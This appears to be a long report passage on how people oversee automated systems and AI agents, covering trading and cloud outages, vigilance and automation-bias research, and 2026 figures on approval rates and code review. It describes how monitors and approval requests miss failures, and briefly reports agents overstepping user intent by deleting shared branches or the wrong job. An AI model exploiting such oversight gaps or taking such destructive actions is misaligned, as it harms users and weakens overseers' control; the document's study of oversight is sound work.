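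On 1 August, the eighth server began to run Power Peg whenever an order arrived with that setting. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

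Senior staff at Knight noticed almost at once that a huge position was building up in one account. But the monitoring screen had no alarms, didn't show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. The router kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

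Knight had lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million a minute, by the time it stopped sending orders. The engineers had to understand the router to repair it, but they only needed to know that it was trading wildly to disconnect it. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on this.

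### Limits before each order

A pre-trade limit is a check that an order must pass before it reaches the market. In May 2010, the chairman of the CFTC testified that the two main US futures exchanges already automatically rejected orders priced outside a reasonable range or above a maximum size. That November, the SEC adopted a "market access rule" for share brokers. Brokers had to have automated controls that blocked orders if they would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, had an unreasonable price or size, or looked like duplicates.

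The rule came before Knight's failure, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. They had mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The missing checks were simple. The router could have compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it, which would have revealed that 212 orders were producing millions. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but no program enforced it. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace of that morning, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A person could set such a limit in advance, with time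 to think, but no person could have enforced it at that speed. This is the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux describe, but it also requires connecting the limit to something that can stop the orders.

### An empty address at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Its services find one another through DNS, the system that translates a name into a network address. DynamoDB, an AWS database that many other services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. AWS updates them with automation much like the autonomic computing IBM had imagined. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans.

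AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how these programs erased the database's address for northern Virginia in October 2025. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, now replaced the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which had just gone live. The address record was left empty, and in a state that stopped every Enactor from repairing it. The night and the following day went like this, in Pacific time:

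- 23:48: The address disappears, and customers and other AWS services can no longer connect to the database.
- 00:38: Engineers identify the DNS record as the source.
- 02:25: They finish restoring the records by hand. The system that manages AWS's physical servers now tries to re-establish contact with all of them at once, and stops making progress.
- 04:14: After several other attempts, engineers limit the incoming work and restart parts of that system. They have no established procedure for this failure.
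- 06:52: Monitoring detects that automatic health checks are removing healthy machines from service, because the network settings of new machines haven't caught up.
- 09:36: Engineers switch off the automatic removal, and the healthy machines return.
- 14:20: AWS counts the disruption as over.

AWS's engineers noticed the failure immediately and found the source in 50 minutes, far sooner than FirstEnergy's operators. But the repair took another hour and 47 minutes, and the consequences lasted almost 12 hours more. Some of the engineers' tools had failed, and they had to restore those before they could continue. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure also disrupted the messaging service Signal for hours.

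Engineers ended the outage partly by slowing the automation down or turning it off. The health checks worked as designed but gave misleading results because the network was still recovering, which the engineers could take into account. Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault. To restrain automated repairs, it also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove when health checks fail.

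### Paging people on symptoms

The software industry has had a way to oversee large systems since 2003, when Google began a practice called site reliability engineering. Engineers set a target for how well a service should work for its users, and programs measure the service against it. The engineers don't have to watch screens for trouble, because whoever is on duty gets an urgent message, called a page, when the service is at risk of missing the target.

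Suppose an online shop decides that 99.9% of its requests should succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1% is its "error budget". If 1.5% of requests start to fail, the shop will use up the month's budget in two days, so a program pages an engineer, even at night. If failures stay slightly above 0.1%, the engineer can look into them in the morning. When the budget is gone, the team typically stops releasing new features and works on reliability. People have decided in advance how much failure is acceptable and how to respond.

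Engineers who follow this practice prefer pages about symptoms, such as customers being unable to pay, to pages about causes, such as a busy processor. A large system has many possible causes of failure, and most do no harm on a given day because something else takes over. Paging about all of them would overwhelm the engineer with false alarms. FirstEnergy's IT staff received pages about failed servers and then checked whether the processes were running again. They could have tested for the symptom by sending a trial alarm and asking the control room whether it had arrived.

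### Safe states for AI agents

In all four cases, engineers could define a healthy system in numbers. A transmission line has a rated load, a share has yesterday's price, a router should send no more than its customers ordered, and a working service has an address. The failures happened anyway because the numbers didn't reach anyone, reached people who couldn't interpret them, or weren't set up to trigger an automatic stop.

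The engineer with 50 agents can use some of the same methods. A program can count each agent's actions, spending, failed logins and connections to outside addresses, and pause the agent when a count is too high. Pausing an agent usually does less harm than disconnecting a power line, although it may leave a job half done. Limits on total effect are especially useful. A rule against deleting a table doesn't prevent an agent from emptying the billing table row by row, but a cap of 1,000 deleted rows an hour would stop it. If the table has 40,000 rows, the engineer would still have 39,000 and time to find out why the agent was deleting rows.

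A cap on how many rows an agent can delete is harder to choose than a trading limit, because the normal number varies so much between tasks. An agent that removes expired records might properly delete 100,000 rows in a morning, while another might do serious harm by deleting one. The engineer would spend her day raising a low cap for legitimate jobs, but a high cap would not prevent harmful deletions from the billing table.

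The operator has no measurement for much of what agents do. Suppose one agent changes the rule for refunds so that some customers receive too little. The change takes three actions, every test passes, the servers run normally and no customer sees an error message. Only someone who knows what the company owes those customers can see that anything is wrong. Under site reliability engineering, an alert would page the operator if refunds stopped, but not if they went out promptly in the wrong amount, unless someone had thought to check the amounts.

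The source of the measurements matters too. The sensors on FirstEnergy's lines worked independently of the lines, which had no way to bypass them. An agent can often complete a task in a way that its limits don't cover, even without intending to evade them. If the only evidence that a job went well is the agent's own summary, the engineer has no independent reading to compare it against, which is the problem Mitchell and colleagues describe. She can solve part of it by taking her counts from the database and the payment system instead of from the agents, and by having someone in billing compare a few refunds each week with what customers were owed.

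## How reliably do people notice rare failures in automated systems?

A clerk who compares a few refunds each week with what customers were owed will find nearly all of them correct. Her check protects customers only if she still notices a wrong one. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, using dials, luggage, mammograms and simulated cockpits. People miss rare failures for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

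### Attention over a long watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators in the Royal Air Force missed signals on long patrols. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small equal steps. Now and then the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they pressed a key if they noticed the jump. They missed more jumps in the second half hour than in the first, and after that they got worse only slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

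In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied Mackworth's work to the operators of chemical plants and other automated processes. She argued that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people can't monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so alarms have to do it. This conclusion is stronger than Mackworth's results support, since his volunteers were still catching most of the jumps at the end of two hours. But a person who misses a substantial share of failures is still a poor final safeguard.

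Mackworth's volunteers could also miss a jump by glancing away for a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals like this, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. The engineer with 50 agents is in the volunteers' position when she watches a live dashboard. When she reads a transcript, she can take as long as she likes over each line, more like the radiologist, but people miss rare things under those conditions too.

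### Rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets in displays somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

These were laboratory tasks, and specialists at their real work might do better. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of this in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing anything unusual about the added cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30%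 of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

The later session included more cancers, but the radiologists also knew that it was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable, but a radiologist in an experiment can also flag a doubtful image without calling a healthy woman back for more tests, which may explain some of the improvement. A fairer comparison is hard to arrange because radiologists in a real clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

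People seem to miss even rarer targets much more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. The effect probably matters less when a failure is obvious to anyone who looks at it.

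### Why people miss them

A reviewer can miss more failures even if her ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones hasn't declined. Suppose the engineer gives each of the day's 10,000 actions a suspicion score. The harmless actions average 0 and the 20 harmful ones average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Because the two groups' scores overlap, she has to choose a threshold and flag the actions that score above it.

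| Score needed for a flag | Harmful actions caught (of 20) | Harmless actions flagged (of 9,980) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 16 | 499 | 503 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 62 | 72 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 19 |

The top row repeats the counts from the earlier table of her day. She distinguishes harmful from harmless actions equally well in all three rows, because the averages remain 2.5 apart, but in the lower rows she needs more evidence before she flags an action. With a threshold of 3.5 she makes the fewest mistakes but lets 17 of the 20 harmful actions through. Someone whose flags keep turning out to be false has good reason to raise the threshold, as in the lower rows. The top row uses the best possible threshold only if a missed failure is about 186 times as bad as a false alarm.

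Sensitivity is the distance between the average strength of evidence people perceive when a target is present and when it is absent. The criterion is the threshold of evidence above which they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, and their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, since the smaller studies reported more extreme results, which can happen when journals prefer striking findings. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

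The mammogram results fit this account only in part. Sensitivity, written *d′*, can be worked out from the share of cancers that readers flagged (*H*) and the share of healthy cases that they flagged (*F*):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations. In the high-prevalence session, *H* was 88% and *F* was 27%, so *d′* was about 1.8. In the clinic, *H* was 70% and *F* was 20%, so *d′* was about 1.4. The radiologists therefore demanded more evidence in the clinic, but they may also have distinguished cancers somewhat less well there. With 50 images of each kind, the second difference could be chance.

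People can also miss a target because they stop searching too soon. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that people answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. People seem to have one threshold for deciding that something is a target and another for deciding that they have looked long enough. An engineer who stops reading a transcript early won't see a failure at line 4,000, even if she would have found it suspicious.

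Some misses are slips of the hand. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference too small to rule out chance with ten people per group. Participants had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They answered in under three seconds on average, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste explains the errors of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The result applies most directly to someone who clicks through approval requests, because she too may realise a moment later what she has just approved, though an undo button would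 help her only if the action can still be undone.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, urging people to be more suspicious will do little, and shorter shifts or more varied work may be more effective.

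### Feedback and planted targets

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right, even though such feedback might be expected to help. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn not to expect one. A company that tells the engineer "no problem found" after each of a thousand approvals could make her less likely to object to the next one.

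Misleading feedback can also lead people to flag more targets, as it did in experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, where researchers exaggerated how many targets people were missing. An employer would have trouble continuing this deception, because reviewers who discovered it would have little reason to believe later reports of their errors.

Researchers have also tried many ways of making people search more thoroughly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did not reduce the effect, including showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. Having two people search has given mixed results.

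Planting known targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback to the 250 ordinary ones increased the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays. The extra displays helped equally whether they came as a block or were scattered through the task. Airports already do something similar by using software to add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, although mainly to train and test staff.

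The benefit has limits. When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye-movement recordings suggested that planted targets draw people's eyes to similar-looking items without making them inspect more of the display. Planted deletions might therefore teach the engineer to spot deletions while she still misses wrong refunds. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms, though Becker and colleagues found no such increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

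The experiment also used many planted targets. The 50 planted Ts in the scattered version raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a stream of 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, a company would have to plant about 3,300 fake failures a day. Planting far fewer may also help, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Trust in a machine that usually works

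An overseer usually sees a machine's assessment as well as the evidence. Complacency means checking the machine less because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 with a simulated cockpit. Participants steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that was supposed to detect engine malfunctions but sometimes failed to. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those with the variable one.

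In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the engine readings. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. So the participants with three jobs were able to watch the system, but they focused on the jobs that seemed to need their attention. The engineer also has other work, and she can reasonably turn to it when a monitor has been right all month. Deliberately varying the monitor's reliability might keep her alert, but it would also cause more failures. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it.

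Automation bias can mislead even an overseer who looks at the evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

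| Experience of reader | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps include both the help readers got from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones, so they overstate the harm. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a commercial product's should be. Still, even very experienced radiologists, with the image in front of them, were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

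In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the same nine readers assessed brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI, which isolated the harm the AI caused. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read them without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so the protection that experience gave is uncertain. These AI errors were false alarms, but an overseer of agents faces more danger when a monitor marks a harmful action as safe, because she then has no reason to look further.

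### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper about chemical plants and flight decks explains why better automation can make the human part of the job harder. She describes designers who see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the operator away. Designers make mistakes too, and their errors can become a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person who does them.

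Usually the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, an expert may have become a beginner again. Yet when the operator takes over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual.

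Knowledge fades in the same way, and people who have never run the process may never acquire it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. Suppose the engineer wrote the billing software herself before the company had agents. She may remember which table it reads from, but a successor who has only supervised agents may never have had a reason to find out.

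Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

If operators rely on an alarm system, someone still has to notice when the alarms fail, as FirstEnergy discovered in 2003. Bainbridge observed that making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. For example, an agent that retries a failing database command until it succeeds completes its task but hides an early sign that the database is in trouble.

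Bainbridge's most serious objection is that checking the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for a person. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than people do, then asks a person to confirm that those decisions are right. The person can't repeat them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the person and the computer disagree, nobody knows which to believe, since the company installed the computer because it considered human judgement inadequate.

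That conclusion is too general, because a person can check work she could not have done, as long as the result is easier to judge than to produce. The engineer could not translate a program as fast as 64 instances of Claude, but she can tell that customers should not receive bills for twice what they owe. Bainbridge's objection applies fully where judging the result is as hard as producing it.

She ended her list by suggesting that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they seldom have to step in and so get the least practice.

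### Do skills fade?

*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples and other people's studies, and reports no experiment of its own. A partial test has recently come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for bowel polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect polyps during colonoscopies but used it in only some examinations. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

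This observational study compared different patients in different months. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also can't separate lost skill from lost effort, since a doctor used to the AI's help may just look less carefully. In eye-tracking research, doctors moved their eyes less when they used the AI, which gives some support to the idea that attention changes.

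A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after losing it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not a significant change after adjustment for the patients they saw. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

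The trial was not precise enough to rule out a substantial loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the fall Budzyń and colleagues reported. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

Both results could be true, because Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who were still using AI in other examinations, while Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after the AI was gone. The decline may therefore be real but temporary. Even a temporary decline is a problem for an overseer, because if the engineer has to do the agents' work herself when they fail, she will have been relying on them until then, like the Polish doctors.

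Neither study tests Bainbridge's claim hard, because all of these doctors still performed colonoscopies by hand and the AI only pointed things out, whereas an engineer who supervises agents may stop writing software altogether. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents erode the abilities needed for oversight, and that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the expertise to judge it. They review research on other uses of AI and automation, but do not measure how supervising agents for years affects people.

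### When a person and a machine do better together

People can still be useful alongside a machine, despite the failures of attention and trust described so far. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Wilson and colleagues cite against easy claims for human oversight, covers 106 experiments and 370 results. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. But they did better than people alone, and when people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both.

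In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they were using it, but made no significant difference for the experienced doctors. Someone who already finds nearly everything the machine finds has little to gain from its advice. Combining a person and a machine helps most when each has information the other lacks and the person can tell which of them to believe. For example, an engineer may be slower than an automated monitor to spot a suspicious command, but may be the only one who knows that the company promised a customer a refund by telephone.

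The people in these experiments shared a task with the machine, which few overseers do. Counting correct answers also doesn't show how much harm each mistake does. A reviewer who wrongly delays ten harmless changes but stops one agent from sending customer records to a stranger has lowered the share of correct decisions, yet she may still be worth employing.

### From X-rays to transcripts

None of these experiments put anyone in charge of a fleet of software agents, so 30% should not be treated as the miss rate for software. The effect of rarity probably carries over, since it appears in searches for letters, tools, weapons and tumours. But most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%. The invented fleet has a base rate of 0.2%, and a well-run company might have a much lower one. Larger differences in prevalence went with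 larger shifts in criterion, so people may well miss more failures at these rates than in the laboratory.

Whether an overseer has to respond to each case also matters. An approval request resembles an experimental trial, because she has to answer yes or no before the next one comes. Mitchell and colleagues report that users of AI agents stop paying close attention when they face many such requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Someone watching a dashboard doesn't have to answer at regular intervals. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* studied people who watched for targets under this condition and did not find the usual change in false alarms. The paper suggests that people who aren't forced to decide each time may rely less on a general expectation that nothing will be there. If so, someone watching a dashboard would be less biased by that expectation, but would still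 face Mackworth's problem of attention fading over time.

AI agents can also explain their answers, unlike a polyp detection system that only draws a box on the image. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. An explanation could also help an engineer catch a wrong answer, if it cites evidence and the engineer checks it.

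The largest difference between the radiologist's task and the engineer's is what each has to notice. The tumour is visible on the radiologist's screen, even if she overlooks it, but nothing in the command that deletes the billing table shows the engineer that it is harmful. Reading the command more carefully won't help her, but searching for every program that uses the table might. Unlike the people in most of these experiments, she can run that search before she decides, if she has time and something makes her suspect she needs to.

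## How closely do people supervise AI agents today?

In 2026, several companies that build or use AI agents published counts of how often people approve an action, interrupt an agent or comment on its work. Nearly all the counts come from software development. They show what overseers did but give much less information about what overseers missed.

### Approving 93% of requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can change files and run commands on the user's computer, but by default it asks for approval first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that approval fatigue sets in over time. Anthropic doesn't give the sample, period or method behind the figure. It was also introducing a feature that replaces most of the requests with an automated monitor, so it had a reason to present approval as an empty habit.

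A high acceptance rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. If two in 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect overseer who refused only harmful requests would accept 99.8% of the total. Real users also refuse harmless actions because they want the work done differently. Suppose five of 1,000 requests are harmful and an engineer refuses 70. Her acceptance rate is 93% whether those 70 include all five harmful requests or none of them, but her miss rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

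Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes examples of what a supervisor would have to catch. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same software). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic attributes the mistakes in its log to agents that were trying to help and went further than the user intended. Such commands look like sensible next steps, so a user could read one carefully and still approve it.

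People stop some of the dangerous actions that AI agents attempt. Anthropic collected 52 real examples of such actions from its employees' sessions. Employees refused some of them, while others were discovered only afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many fell into each group, so readers can't get a rough idea of how often its staff let a dangerous action through.

### More freedom and more interruptions

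Users can also let the agent work without asking. Anthropic's February 2026 study of how much autonomy people give Claude Code found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share is over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to the website Dear Hueman.

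One reading is that people become less attentive over time. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless, finds the requests tiresome and turns them off. Similarly, the participants in the simulated cockpit checked a reliable system less and gave their attention to other work.

On the other reading, experienced users have moved from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they monitor the agent and step in when something looks wrong. They can recognise a run that is going well, so they let routine edits go ahead. The interruptions support this reading somewhat, because people who had stopped watching would probably interrupt less often.

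But part of the rise in interruptions may come from users turning off approval requests. Without requests to refuse, they can object only by interrupting, so the total number of objections may not have risen. People also interrupt an agent to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. And users who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up after ten, so the figures don't show that any one person changed.

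Even an experienced user leaves about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the log looks the same whether she was watching them or making coffee. More informative measurements are possible. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people spend on each review, whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether they catch errors that someone has planted in the agent's work. The timing of interruptions would help as well. The two readings predict different results:

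| Measurement | If attention is eroding | If users are watching for trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Planted harmful actions | Experienced users catch fewer than new users | Experienced users catch at least as many |
| Time spent on each review | Falls for risky and routine actions alike | Falls for routine actions only |
| Requests for more information | Stay rare when the stakes rise | Become more common when the stakes rise |
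| Timing of interruptions | Mostly after the damage is visible | Mostly before an irreversible step |

Planted actions would be the most direct test, because they give an actual miss rate. If new users caught 80% of planted actions and experienced users caught 60%, only about 80 planted actions in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Anthropic has analysed some 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people for another report, so it has plenty of users it could ask to take part. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge staff, and staff could learn to score well without overseeing any better.

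### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's staff may work with more agents than almost anyone else. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the agents employees directed ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. These ratios compare running time, not work done. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the paper assumes a 40-hour week for people and adds up the time of all the agents, including helpers that agents start themselves.

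Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents also spent about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions waiting for a person. These waits don't necessarily show strong human control, because Diario TI describes them as waits for new instructions, which means the agent has already finished its previous task. It can't continue until the employee responds, but she can respond without reading what it did.

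Long waits suggest that employees have exceeded their fan-out, with more agents open than they can attend to promptly. Or the employees may be in meetings, which take up 20% more of the median employee's time than a year earlier.

Many employees cannot read everything their AI agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to do so. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the paper's figures by department. Reading a week of one person's agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

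The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours is more than six million words. Each engineer would need over ten full-time readers to read it all. The hypothetical engineer with 50 agents needed 28 hours to read a day's actions, and on these figures a real engineer at Anthropic would need about three times as long. Much of what an agent writes is repetitive, so nobody has to read all of it. But 250 words a minute is a speed for following a text, and judging whether a change to billing software is correct takes longer.

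Employees have responded by spending more of their effort managing agents. The share of their Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Meta-work includes building tools that show what agents are doing, having one agent review another's output, and using an agent to sort requests from other agents. The argument from scale predicts this kind of handover. However, the 22% doesn't measure oversight alone, because meta-work also includes writing specifications for agents.

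People now have to sort agents' requests by urgency because the agents don't signal it. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared agents to children who are equally insistent whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. If every request sounds the same, the engineer has to read them all to find the urgent ones.

NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that two of the paper's four authors are economists at Anthropic, which sells these agents. The paper presents the company as a possible early indicator for others, but few employers have such easy access to agents or have staff who help build the ones they use.

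### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a more ordinary company, a mid-sized software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the main version.

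The firm reached that point in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end of that period. He and colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to the AI tools themselves, but reviewers had to handle the full increase.

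The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Human review changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
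| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 at the end of the year, so the number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add. When people did discuss AI-written changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The main loss was that people discussed fewer changes.

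Practice elsewhere varies widely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public records of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. For contributors classed as fleet operators, the share fell below 30%. It was 40% in projects that stayed active throughout, which is the fairer comparison. These contributors' share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI-written changes were detectable in the records, so much of the gap has to do with who they are or what they work on.

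*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the typical project, almost nobody merges changes without review, whether a person or an agent wrote them. Projects that do skip review merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without it, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that developers focus their reviews on changes they consider risky.

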